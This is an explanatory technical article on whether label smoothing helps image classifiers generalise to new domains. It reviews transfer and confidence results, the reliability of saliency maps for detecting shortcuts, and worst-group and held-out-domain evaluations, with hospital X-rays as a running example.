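Label smoothing raised R² from 0.349 to 0.420 and ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. But linear classifiers trained on the frozen networks' penultimate layer were less accurate with smoothing on seven of eight other datasets. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 54.8% on car models, for example, and from 74.6% to 72.7% on types of food.

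The exception was a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.9%. Twenty-five of those breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the features are overfitted to the original classes rather than to the original pictures. In a further test, networks with greater class separation did better when a new classifier was trained to recognise the ImageNet classes again from 40,000 pictures.

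They also used the frozen ImageNet networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They scored each classifier by the area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the larger of two tests, with 22,431 X-rays, smoothing lowered this score by 0.5 to 1.3 points for every condition. A hospital can avoid most of this drop by fine-tuning the whole network instead of freezing it. Standard networks fine-tuned on the eight photograph datasets averaged 86.2% accuracy, and smoothed ones averaged 86.3%.

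### What MaxSup changes

Zhou and colleagues trace part of the compression to error amplification, their term for the way the smoothing penalty favours larger mistakes. The penalty is α/K times the sum of the true class's margins over the other classes. When another class has a higher score, its margin is negative and reduces the penalty. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a wrong class that leads by 5 points contributes −0.05 and one that leads by 10 contributes −0.10, so the penalty alone is lower for the bigger mistake.

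The full smoothed loss still corrects a mistake, but less strongly than standard training does. If the model gives the true class a probability of 1%, standard training pushes that class's score up at a rate of 0.99 and the smoothed loss at a rate of 0.90.

MaxSup, an alternative to label smoothing, penalises the gap between the highest class score and the average score, even if the highest-scoring class is wrong. It is the same as label smoothing when the prediction is right, but lowers the wrong class's score when the prediction is wrong. In tests with a small vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing, 75.91% with label smoothing and 76.12% with MaxSup. Using only the error-amplifying part of label smoothing's penalty lowered accuracy to 73.63%. Removing that part gave 75.98%, a gain over full label smoothing that is too small to show that error amplification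 matters much for accuracy.

MaxSup changed the features of a ResNet-50 more clearly. The table shows distances on ImageNet validation images and the accuracy of linear classifiers on two other datasets, using the wider search over weight penalties. Online label smoothing adjusts its soft targets during training based on the network's predictions.

| Training method | Distance within a class | Class separation (R²) | CIFAR-10 | Bird species |
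|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.331 | 0.445 | 91.7% | 70.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 0.461 | 90.1% | 64.5% |
| Online label smoothing | 0.282 | 0.571 | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 0.497 | 91.0% | 67.3% |

MaxSup keeps more within-class variation than label smoothing and transfers better, though not as well as standard training. Neither measure in the table fully explains transfer. MaxSup separates the classes more than label smoothing does, which should make it transfer worse if Kornblith and colleagues are right. A penalty on the size of all the scores kept more within-class variation (0.314) than MaxSup, but in the earlier CIFAR-10 test, with the narrower search, it scored 72.4%, below label smoothing's 74.6%.

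### The same classes in a new domain

Kudo's suggestion concerns the same classes in a new domain, so poor transfer to new classes does not count against it. Telling car models apart requires details that the single ImageNet class "sports car" does not. A pneumonia classifier at a new hospital still needs to recognise the same disease, so losing unrelated details might do no harm.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested networks on new kinds of images without retraining them. Smoothing raised accuracy from 21.8% to 22.5% on sketches of the ImageNet classes and from 36.8% to 37.8% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. On two further sets of photographs, the gains were 0.7 and 1.1 points. These gains are close to the 0.6-point gain on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so smoothing seems to have made the networks slightly better overall, with no special advantage in new domains. Zhou and colleagues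 found no gain on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The error rate was 35.4% with standard training and 35.9% with smoothing, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Confidence is a bigger problem than accuracy. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* examines classifiers that answer only when they are confident and pass other cases to a person. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures with 50,889 sketches and looked at the 10% of predictions in which each network was most confident:

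| Training method | Errors on accepted photographs | Errors on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

The smoothed networks made fewer errors over the whole mixture but far more among their most confident predictions, especially on sketches. They also accepted more sketches, with 1,666 at α = 0.1 compared with 1,148 for the standard network. A hospital that sends a radiologist only the X-rays its classifier is unsure about could therefore miss more mistakes at a new site after adopting smoothing, even if overall accuracy improved.

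Xia and colleagues explain this through the scores rather than the compressed features. Compared with standard training, smoothing pushes down the highest score at a rate of

α(1 − P) − α/K,

where P is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the rate is 0.09 for a prediction that is certain to be right and 0.04 for one that is as likely to be wrong as right. Smoothing therefore takes more confidence away from good predictions than from doubtful ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

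Most of this damage can be reversed without retraining. Among predictions with the same stated probability, a smoothed network's mistakes tend to have a higher top score before softmax than its correct predictions. Logit normalisation uses this difference by subtracting the average score, dividing the scores by their overall size and taking the highest result as the measure of confidence. This greatly improved the smoothed networks' ability to reject mistakes but did little for standard ones. The formula for overall size has one setting, which Xia and colleagues chose using labelled validation images, so a hospital should check that the correction still works on images from the new site.

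## Reading saliency maps

Kudo's evidence that label smoothing makes networks ignore redundant features consists of saliency maps from one artificial dataset. On most pictures, the smoothed networks' maps highlight only the digit that determines the label, while the standard networks' maps also highlight the clutter around it. The difference seems real, but other researchers have found saliency maps unreliable for detecting shortcuts. Kudo also did not test whether smoothed networks perform better when the clutter changes.

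### How Grad-CAM works

Kudo made the maps with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM combines these grids, usually those from the last convolutional layer:

1. Run the picture through the network and store the feature maps.
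2. Choose a class and calculate how much its score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly.
3. Average these slopes over each feature map k to get a single weight, w(k).
4. At each place u, multiply the value of every feature map, A(k, u), by its weight and add up the results. Replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

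The fourth step is

M(u) = max(0, Σ w(k)·A(k, u)).

Suppose one feature map responds to loops and has a weight of 2 for the class "8", while another responds to loose stroke ends and has a weight of −1. A place with values of 3 and 1 gets 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and looks bright. A place with values of 0 and 2 gets −2, which is set to zero, so the map is blank there even though the stroke ends lowered the score. Other class activation maps use the same sum but calculate the weights differently, as Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*.

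A saliency map for one class can miss a shortcut that affects only another class's score. For example, an X-ray network might use the scanner's mark on the image only to lower the score for "healthy". That would make "pneumonia" more likely, because softmax depends on the differences between scores, but a map of the "pneumonia" score would not highlight the mark. A map of the difference between the two scores would highlight it.

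The maps are also less precise than they look. A standard ResNet-20, the type of network Kudo used, shrinks a 60 × 60 picture to a 15 × 15 grid by the last layer. Each cell covers 4 × 4 pixels of the finished map but draws on a much wider area of the picture, and a cell near the middle can depend on every pixel. A bright spot over the digit may therefore depend on the clutter next to it.

### Kudo's cluttered digits

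In the original Cluttered MNIST dataset, fragments of other digits surround a handwritten digit. Kudo instead took the fragments from the digit itself, so each 60 × 60 picture contains one digit and 12 random, redundant crops of it.

Kudo trained networks with α = 0 and α = 0.1, again without weight decay, and drew maps for 20 randomly chosen pictures in each of three trials. Random selection rules out hand-picked examples. The smoothed networks' maps highlighted the original digit and left out the crops, except when the digit was a 1. For 1s, the standard networks' maps tended to cover the whole picture, including blank areas, and the smoothed networks' maps did so even more.

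Kudo suggests that the network can't tell whether a straight line is the original 1 or a piece cropped from a 1 or a 7, so it seems to recognise a 1 by the absence of curves anywhere in the picture. This plausible explanation exposes a limit of the experiment. The crops are redundant given the original digit, but the network never receives that digit separately. If it can't pick out the digit, the rest of the picture becomes useful evidence, just as the scanner becomes useful evidence when shrinking an X-ray erases a small patch.

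Accuracy was 97.99% with standard training and 98.05% with smoothing. On 10,000 pictures, the size of the ordinary MNIST test set, the difference is six pictures, which could easily be chance. Using the clutter barely reduced the standard networks' accuracy because the crops always came from the right digit. Kudo did not surround an 8 with pieces of a 3, or test the networks on digits from another source, so the experiment cannot show whether smoothing would have helped in either case.

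Kudo also judged the maps by eye. A program placed each digit in the pictures, so the digit's position was available and an overlap score would have been easy to calculate. Without one, it is unclear how much the maps differed on average or varied between trials.

Label smoothing could also have produced this result by favouring features that vary little within a class. The crops change in shape and position from picture to picture, so the clutter probably varies more within a class than the digit does. In that case, smoothing would favour the digit whether or not the clutter was redundant.

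### Smoothed networks on photographs

The Grad-CAM maps in the MaxSup paper seem to be evidence against the claim that label smoothing makes classifiers ignore redundant features. Zhou and colleagues drew maps for small vision transformers trained on ImageNet with one-hot labels, label smoothing and MaxSup. In the examples shown, the maps for the network trained with label smoothing often highlight unrelated objects, such as poles in a picture of a bird, tubes beside a goldfish and caps in a picture of a house finch. In pictures of a shark and a monkey, they miss parts of the animal, such as fins, tails or facial contours.

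These examples do not show that smoothing increases the use of the background. Zhou and colleagues compare the smoothed network's maps with MaxSup's but do not discuss how they differ from the standard network's, which appear in the same figure. They say that precision and recall scores for the target regions support their conclusion, but give no values. A few pictures also can't show how often a smoothed network highlights the wrong object.

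The absence of fins and tails from the saliency maps is compatible with Kudo's claim, but it doesn't suggest better generalisation to new domains, because fins and tails, like a camel's neck, are part of the animal in every domain.

### Checking that a map depends on the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether its maps changed. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

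Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. This method traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. The maps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

Ordinary Grad-CAM passed, so the difference between Kudo's two sets of maps probably reflects a difference between the networks. However, Grad-CAM's maps for ImageNet stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed, as measured by SSIM, a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures.

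The same experiments show why judging maps by eye is risky. The outline of a bird was still visible in integrated gradients maps after several blocks of layers had received random weights. But the rank correlation with the original map, taking sign into account, had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline came from the photograph, because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a blank picture by the average slope of the model's output between the two pictures.

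Researchers still use this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer designed to show how each image patch contributes to the prediction, and found that replacing its weights with random ones changed the maps a great deal. But a map that passes can still highlight the wrong region, because the check only shows that the map depends on the weights, not that the prediction depends on that region.

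### Finding a shortcut nobody has named

Kudo knew where the clutter was, but a hospital may not know what its network has learned to use, and this makes saliency maps much less helpful. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to one class.

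They first confirmed which networks used the shortcut by adding it to pictures that each network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this switched its prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

They then tested four kinds of saliency map, though not Grad-CAM, by comparing each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For maps of the plain slopes, the average SSIM was:

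| Pictures with a tag | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it, and on the dog pictures they matched the ideal map slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. A hospital that saw a metal token highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that its network relied on the token. The maps were also poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A scanner may similarly change the sharpness or contrast of the whole X-ray without leaving a mark in any one place.

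In the same paper, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who saw saliency maps gave a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. People who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4. Only one group clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. These people had received the warning and saw results from a different method, which tests the network for concepts that the user names in advance.

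In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that such maps contain more information than people can see. They argued that the similarity scores were hard to interpret, and showed that heatmaps of pure noise could score 0.965 when ideal ones scored 1.000. For their own test, they trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their heatmaps. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing.

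This is good evidence that the maps hold some information about shortcuts, but the method would be hard to use in a hospital. The classifier learned from 140 networks for each shortcut, all trained on simple drawn shapes, and somebody had to plant the shortcut first. Accuracy fell to 59–69% on pictures that contained no shortcut and came from a class not linked to one.

Collecting explanations over many examples may work better than inspecting them one at a time. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) kept the parts of each audio clip that most affected a classifier's prediction, asked six AI models to describe them, and used a language model to find descriptions that recurred within a class. For a classifier that used laughter to recognise applause, the process returned "laughter". It also found that speech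 affected the predictions for cars and for liquids, but it described wind in the bird recordings only as "continuous sound".

The process identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. Bolaños and colleagues knew there were four because they had first tested the classifiers on clips without the background sound. Average recall for liquids, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without speech. In a fifth case, dogs with a ticking clock, removing the clock made no significant difference, and the process did not detect a clock. The explanations were useful for choosing which sounds to investigate, and testing the classifiers without a sound showed whether it mattered.

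### Better maps without better generalisation

A hospital can rely on saliency maps to choose between smoothed and standard training only if networks with better maps also do better in new domains. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* and found that, on real X-rays, better maps often didn't come with better performance in new domains.

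They built two datasets with planted correlations. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two X-ray collections, while most of the healthy patients came from the other. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the pneumonia cases in the training set had X-rays taken from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. Both correlations were reversed in the test set. The second dataset resembles the portable-scanner example, since portable X-rays are usually taken from front to back.

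Viviano and colleagues compared standard training with several methods that use a mask of the relevant region:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's activations for the full and the masked picture.
- GradMask penalises slopes outside the mask, so that changes there have less effect on the scores.
- Adversarial training discourages activations that reveal whether the picture was masked.

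They scored each map by selecting its strongest pixels, as many as the mask contained, and dividing the area shared by the selection and the mask by the total area they covered together. The table shows this overlap for integrated gradients, along with the AUC (area under the curve), where guessing gives 0.50. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
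|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best result, while its maps moved further from the pneumonia. Two other kinds of map also overlapped it less. GradMask had the best maps by one of those measures, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On the heart task, ActDiff improved the overlap far more than masked training did, but masked training had the higher AUC.

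The maps were still somewhat useful, however. Without the planted correlations, standard training had an overlap of 0.42 on hearts and 0.10 on pneumonia, so introducing the shortcut made its maps worse. The maps were much less reliable for comparing training methods, which is how Kudo used them, because changing the loss can change how a network spreads information over its feature maps without a corresponding change in its predictions.

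Viviano and colleagues also tested an artificial task, telling one cross from two, where a box in the corner was the shortcut. Better maps generally did go with better test accuracy on this task, although masked training generalised well even though its maps still highlighted the box. Kudo's cluttered digits look more like this task than like the X-rays, so a relationship that holds for the digits may not hold for hospital images.

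The study is also limited by its small datasets, extreme shifts and rough masks. The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, and the masks for pneumonia were boxes. A shortcut inside the mask would have counted as good evidence. Viviano and colleagues say more tests in other settings are needed before anyone can rule out a relationship between good maps and good generalisation.

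### Training the network to use the object

The best contrary evidence comes from *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization* (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2020), which reports that directing a network towards the object improved both its saliency maps and its accuracy in new domains. The network was a ResNet-50, trained with hand-drawn outlines of the objects on about 25,000 photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, horses and skateboards.

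On every fifth pass through the data, they made a Grad-CAM map for each training picture. If the map's brightest point lay on the object, they kept the activations wherever the map was positive and set the rest to zero. If it lay elsewhere, they kept only the activations inside the object's outline. The network therefore had to learn from the object on those passes but could use the whole picture on the others.

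They then tested the network on computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches, none of which it had seen in training. Accuracy rose in all six domains, by an average of 2.56% relative to standard training, or roughly 1.3 percentage points given an average accuracy of about 51%. Accuracy on new photographs from the original source was almost the same, at 62.04% compared with 61.87%. Training on another set of photographs gave a similar pattern.

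People usually preferred the new maps too. Zunino and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge the maps for each of 1,321 photographs, all ones on which the new network had already scored better by an automatic measure. The new network's map won on 887 photographs (67%) and tied on most of the rest.

These results show that training a network to use the object can help slightly in new domains. Zunino and colleagues did not test whether the networks or pictures whose maps improved most also gained the most accuracy, so the results don't show that a better map predicts better accuracy. Their method needs an outline of the object in every training picture. Label smoothing doesn't use these outlines, so if it improves a map, it might do so by favouring whichever region gives the most consistent evidence.

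A tidy saliency map can seem trustworthy even when it highlights a shortcut. Wan and colleagues' 2026 method, which improves accuracy on rare classes, makes the maps for those classes resemble the maps for similar common ones, because common classes usually appear against more varied backgrounds. When it combines several maps from common classes, it gives more weight to those that are smooth and concentrated in a small area. This weighting makes sense if shortcuts produce scattered maps, as a busy background might, but a metal token in the corner of an X-ray would also produce a smooth, concentrated spot. A map that becomes more compact after label smoothing should therefore be compared with the position of the core feature.

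### A stronger test with masks

A hospital could repeat Kudo's comparison more carefully on its own X-rays:

1. Name the suspected shortcut, such as a scanner's metal token, before looking at any maps.
2. Ask radiologists to outline the patch in the lungs, and have someone mark the token. Neither should know which network the pictures will test.
3. Include pictures where the token and the diagnosis disagree, and make maps for the class that usually goes with the token.
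4. Train about ten networks with smoothing and ten without, using different random starting weights but otherwise the same settings.
5. Make maps with Grad-CAM and at least one method that doesn't use slopes. Viviano and colleagues used occlusion, which blanks out one square of the picture at a time and records how much the scores change.
6. Repeat the maps with random weights, and discard any method whose maps hardly change.

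The simplest score is the share of the map that falls inside the core region:

share = (sum of M inside the region) / (sum of M over the whole picture).

Wan and colleagues use the same normalisation to treat a map as a distribution of evidence over the image. Normalising also makes smoothed and standard networks easier to compare, because label smoothing shrinks the scores and can shrink the map's raw values with them.

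Suppose the patch covers 20% of an X-ray and the token 5%, and Grad-CAM gives these totals for one pair of networks:

| Region | Share of the area | Standard network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20% | 30 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| Token | 5% | 12 (24%) | 3 (15%) |
| Everything else | 75% | 8 (16%) | 2 (10%) |

The smoothed network has the better score, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. An evenly spread map would score 0.20, so both networks' maps favour the patch. But the smoothed network's map still gives the token three times as much weight as an even spread would, which reporting only the share inside the patch would hide. For Kudo's pictures, an evenly spread map would score 0.22, because a 28 × 28 digit covers that fraction of a 60 × 60 picture. The digit 1 would need a separate score.

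One pair of networks is not enough, however. Suppose the hospital trains five of each kind, and the average shares inside the patch are 0.60, 0.55, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.62 with standard training and 0.75, 0.58, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.68 with smoothing. The means are 0.59 and 0.67, so the difference is 0.08, about half the difference in the first pair. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.17, which includes zero. With ten networks of each kind and the same means and spread, the interval would narrow to about 0.02 to 0.14.

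The hospital should also check that occlusion gives a difference in the same direction. If it does, smoothing has probably shifted the maps towards the patch. To find out whether the token still changes any diagnoses, the hospital has to alter the token in the pictures.

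## Testing on altered inputs and unseen domains

Label smoothing has slightly improved accuracy in new domains in some tests, but made no difference or reduced it in others. In the most direct test, it raised accuracy at new camera-trap locations from 38.8% to 42.1%, but a penalty on large scores helped at least as much without any soft targets. None of these tests measured whether the smoothed networks relied less on redundant features. To measure that, researchers have to change a redundant feature and leave the core feature unchanged.

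### Changing the token and keeping the lungs

Suppose a hospital suspects that its network diagnoses pneumonia partly from a metal token in the corner of the X-ray. It can take X-rays that weren't used to train the network, erase the token from those that have it, add it to those that don't, and run the original and edited versions through the network. The lungs are the same in both versions, so any change in the diagnosis comes from the edit. Editing can leave traces that affect the diagnosis, so the hospital should also make edits of the same size in places where the token never appears and count how many diagnoses change.

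Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this kind of test for text. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, some features correlate with a label, as the word "never" often does with contradiction. A language model proposed such features as rules that a computer can check, and a statistical test kept those that correlated with a label. For each one, they checked whether the classifier gave the associated label unusually often on examples where that label was wrong. A language model then rewrote examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label, and a different model checked the result. If the predicted probability of the associated label fell clearly after the rewrite, they concluded that the classifier used the feature.

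Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten features and found that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, although both classifiers had learned from the same data. On film reviews, the rewrites confirmed no feature found through the correlations or the screening. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't show that a network uses the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava used only standard training, so their results don't show what label smoothing would change.

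If the test is repeated with smoothed networks, it would be better to count changed predictions than to measure changes in probability. Suppose a standard network has a margin of 10 on a pneumonia picture, a smoothed one has a margin of 2.94, and the token contributes 30% of the margin in each. Erasing the token lowers the margins to 7 and 2.06. The probability of pneumonia falls by less than 0.001 in the standard network and by 0.063 in the smoothed one. The smoothed network therefore seems about 70 times more dependent on the token, even though the token's share of the margin is the same and neither diagnosis changes. Counting changed diagnoses avoids this problem because multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its diagnoses.

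Kudo's cluttered digits would suit this test well. A program could replace the crops around an 8 with crops of a 3 and count how many predictions change in classifiers trained with and without label smoothing.

### Accuracy on the worst group

Some features are hard to edit. For example, a scanner may change the contrast of the whole X-ray in a way that nobody knows how to reverse exactly. The hospital can still sort its existing X-rays by diagnosis and scanner, and measure the classifier's accuracy in each group.

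The average over all groups can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the scanner matches the diagnosis in 95% of test pictures, and the network is right on 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%.

At a new hospital where the scanner matches the diagnosis in only 10% of pictures, the same network would be right 72.5% of the time.

Choosing a network by its average can also mean choosing the wrong one. *Just Train Twice* (2021) compares standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss:

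| Accuracy | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Standard training has the better average on both datasets, but is far worse on the worst group.

The baseline also depends heavily on tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Standard training then reached 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 79.7% in CelebA, 13 and 32 points higher than in the table. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, standard training's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points, averaged over four datasets. A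 smoothed network tuned with group labels could therefore look much better than a standard one tuned without them, even if smoothing had no effect.

Idrissi and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, discarding training examples at random until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this keeps 224 of the 4,795 pictures, because the smallest of the four groups has 56, but it raised worst-group accuracy to 89.1%. On CelebA the figure was 85.6%. A hospital that knows which scanner took each picture can try this as easily as label smoothing.

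Published results for plain label smoothing on Waterbirds or CelebA are hard to find. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on these datasets but did not include label smoothing, and Puli and colleagues tested other losses that limit the margin. Kudo's suggestion that smoothing might lead to unbiased models therefore has little direct support from the usual benchmarks for this kind of bias.

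A good worst-group result may not hold either if the pictures within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the smallest groups. Most existing methods had notably lower worst-group accuracy on it, although the backgrounds and the two classes were the same. A hospital could have the same problem if the few pneumonia patients on its fixed scanner were mostly young adults and those at the next hospital were mostly elderly.

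### Holding out a whole domain

To test for changes that nobody has listed, researchers keep an entire domain out of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed provides a standard procedure for this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LFME*, used it as follows:

1. Set one domain aside, such as all the sketches.
2. Train networks on the other domains with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size.
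3. Choose the best of these networks using pictures held back from the training domains.
4. Measure its accuracy on the domain set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat the procedure for every domain, with three random seeds, and average the results.

PACS has 9,991 pictures in seven classes, divided into photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. TerraIncognita has 24,788 of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, taken at four locations and sorted into ten classes. Testing one method on either dataset takes 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 training runs.

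Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Using pictures from the new domain to choose a network can make a method seem to work much better than it would at an unseen site, as happened with IRM on the coloured digits.

Researchers should also choose the smoothing strength α without such pictures. The simplest way is to include α among the random settings in step 2, with zero as a possible value. However, the validation pictures in step 3 come from the same hospitals as the training pictures and contain the same shortcuts, so using them to choose α can lead researchers to a value that suits those shortcuts.

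A hospital group can reduce this risk by choosing α according to how well networks perform at hospitals they weren't trained on. Suppose it has data from hospitals A, B and C, and wants to use the network at D. For each α, it trains three networks, each on two of the hospitals, and tests each one on the hospital left out. It then picks the α with the best average accuracy, trains a new network on all three hospitals, and tests that network once on D. If the group adjusts α after seeing the results from D, D is no longer an unseen domain. Comparing five values of α takes 15 training runs, or 150 with ten random seeds, before the final network is trained. The chosen α may not be exactly right for the final network, which is trained on three hospitals instead of two.

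### Label smoothing on PACS and TerraIncognita

Chen and colleagues included plain label smoothing and two variants in their comparison. Margin-based smoothing penalises scores that fall too far below the highest one, and adaptive smoothing adjusts the amount of smoothing during training. Their own method, LFME, trains an extra network for each source domain and uses them to guide the main network. All results in the table are for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, pretrained on ImageNet.

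| Training method | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 38.8% |
| Label smoothing | 81.2% | 42.1% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 81.7% | 42.5% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 81.0% | 41.4% |
| One-hot labels with a score penalty | 81.4% | 42.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.9% | 42.0% |
| LFME | 82.4% | 46.3% |

Plain label smoothing beat standard training by 1.4 points on PACS and 3.3 on TerraIncognita. Both gains are about three times the combined error margins, so they are probably real, although each average comes from only three repeats. LFME did better still, but the comparison may favour it because Chen and colleagues drew the strength of its extra term from a wide range, while for the smoothing methods they used the settings suggested in the original papers.

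Soft targets don't seem to be necessary for the gain. The score penalty in the table keeps the one-hot label y and adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ (z(k) − y(k))².

This pulls the true class's score towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the scores can't grow without limit. It helped slightly more than plain smoothing on both datasets. Spectral decoupling, one of the losses that Puli and colleagues used to even out margins, gave similar gains with one-hot labels. The most likely explanation is that all these methods help by limiting the scores.

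The gains varied a lot between domains. On PACS, smoothing added 3.0 points on paintings, 2.0 on cartoons and 0.8 on photographs, but lost 0.3 on sketches. Sketches have little colour or background, so a network that had stopped relying on either might be expected to gain most there. The loss on sketches is weak evidence against the idea that smoothing makes networks ignore redundant features, because the standard network's result there had an error margin of 2.2 points. On TerraIncognita, smoothing added 6.0, 2.9 and 4.1 points at three locations and 0.1 at the fourth.

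A larger network may benefit less. Chen and colleagues report ResNet-50 results for spectral decoupling but not for plain smoothing. With the ResNet-50, spectral decoupling lost its 3.2-point gain on TerraIncognita, scoring 46.4% against 46.5% for standard training, but it still gained 1.3 points on PACS. The standard ResNet-50 was more accurate on both datasets than the smoothed ResNet-18, so a hospital may gain more from a better network than from smoothing its labels.

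Chen and colleagues explain these results in almost the opposite way to Kudo. They argue that standard training makes a network concentrate on a few dominant features, because those are enough to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. They argue that keeping the probabilities less extreme makes the network learn other features too, including ones that several classes share, and that these help when a dominant feature is missing in a new domain. They make this argument for LFME and the score penalty, and think smoothing has a similar effect on the probabilities. On this account, a network might recognise a camel better because it had learned both the hump and the neck, whereas Kudo suggests that ignoring redundant features might help. The accuracies in the table are compatible with either explanation.

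### Results on other kinds of data

On ImageNet, label smoothing helped Kornblith and colleagues' networks little more on new kinds of images than on ordinary test images. For chest X-rays, they trained new classifiers on features learned from ImageNet, so those results don't show how a smoothed network would perform at an unseen hospital. A hospital would have to test this by holding out one of its own sites from training.

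Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Generalizable Multiple-Domain Clustering*, tested smoothing without any human labels. Their system first learned general features from unlabelled pictures. It then froze those features and trained a final layer to sort the pictures into groups, using its own best guesses as labels. They measured how well the groups matched the true classes in a domain that the system had never seen:

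| Dataset | Without smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| Office-Home | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Office31 | 40.4% | 39.2% |

Office-Home and Office31 contain pictures of everyday objects from several sources. The gain on PACS comes almost entirely from photographs, where accuracy rose from 56.8% to 66.6%. Accuracy on the other three domains averaged 46.4% without smoothing and 46.6% with it. The features were frozen, so smoothing could change only how the final layer used them, and the experiment provides no evidence about which features a smoothed network learns. Rozner and colleagues used smoothing because they expected many of the guessed labels to be wrong.

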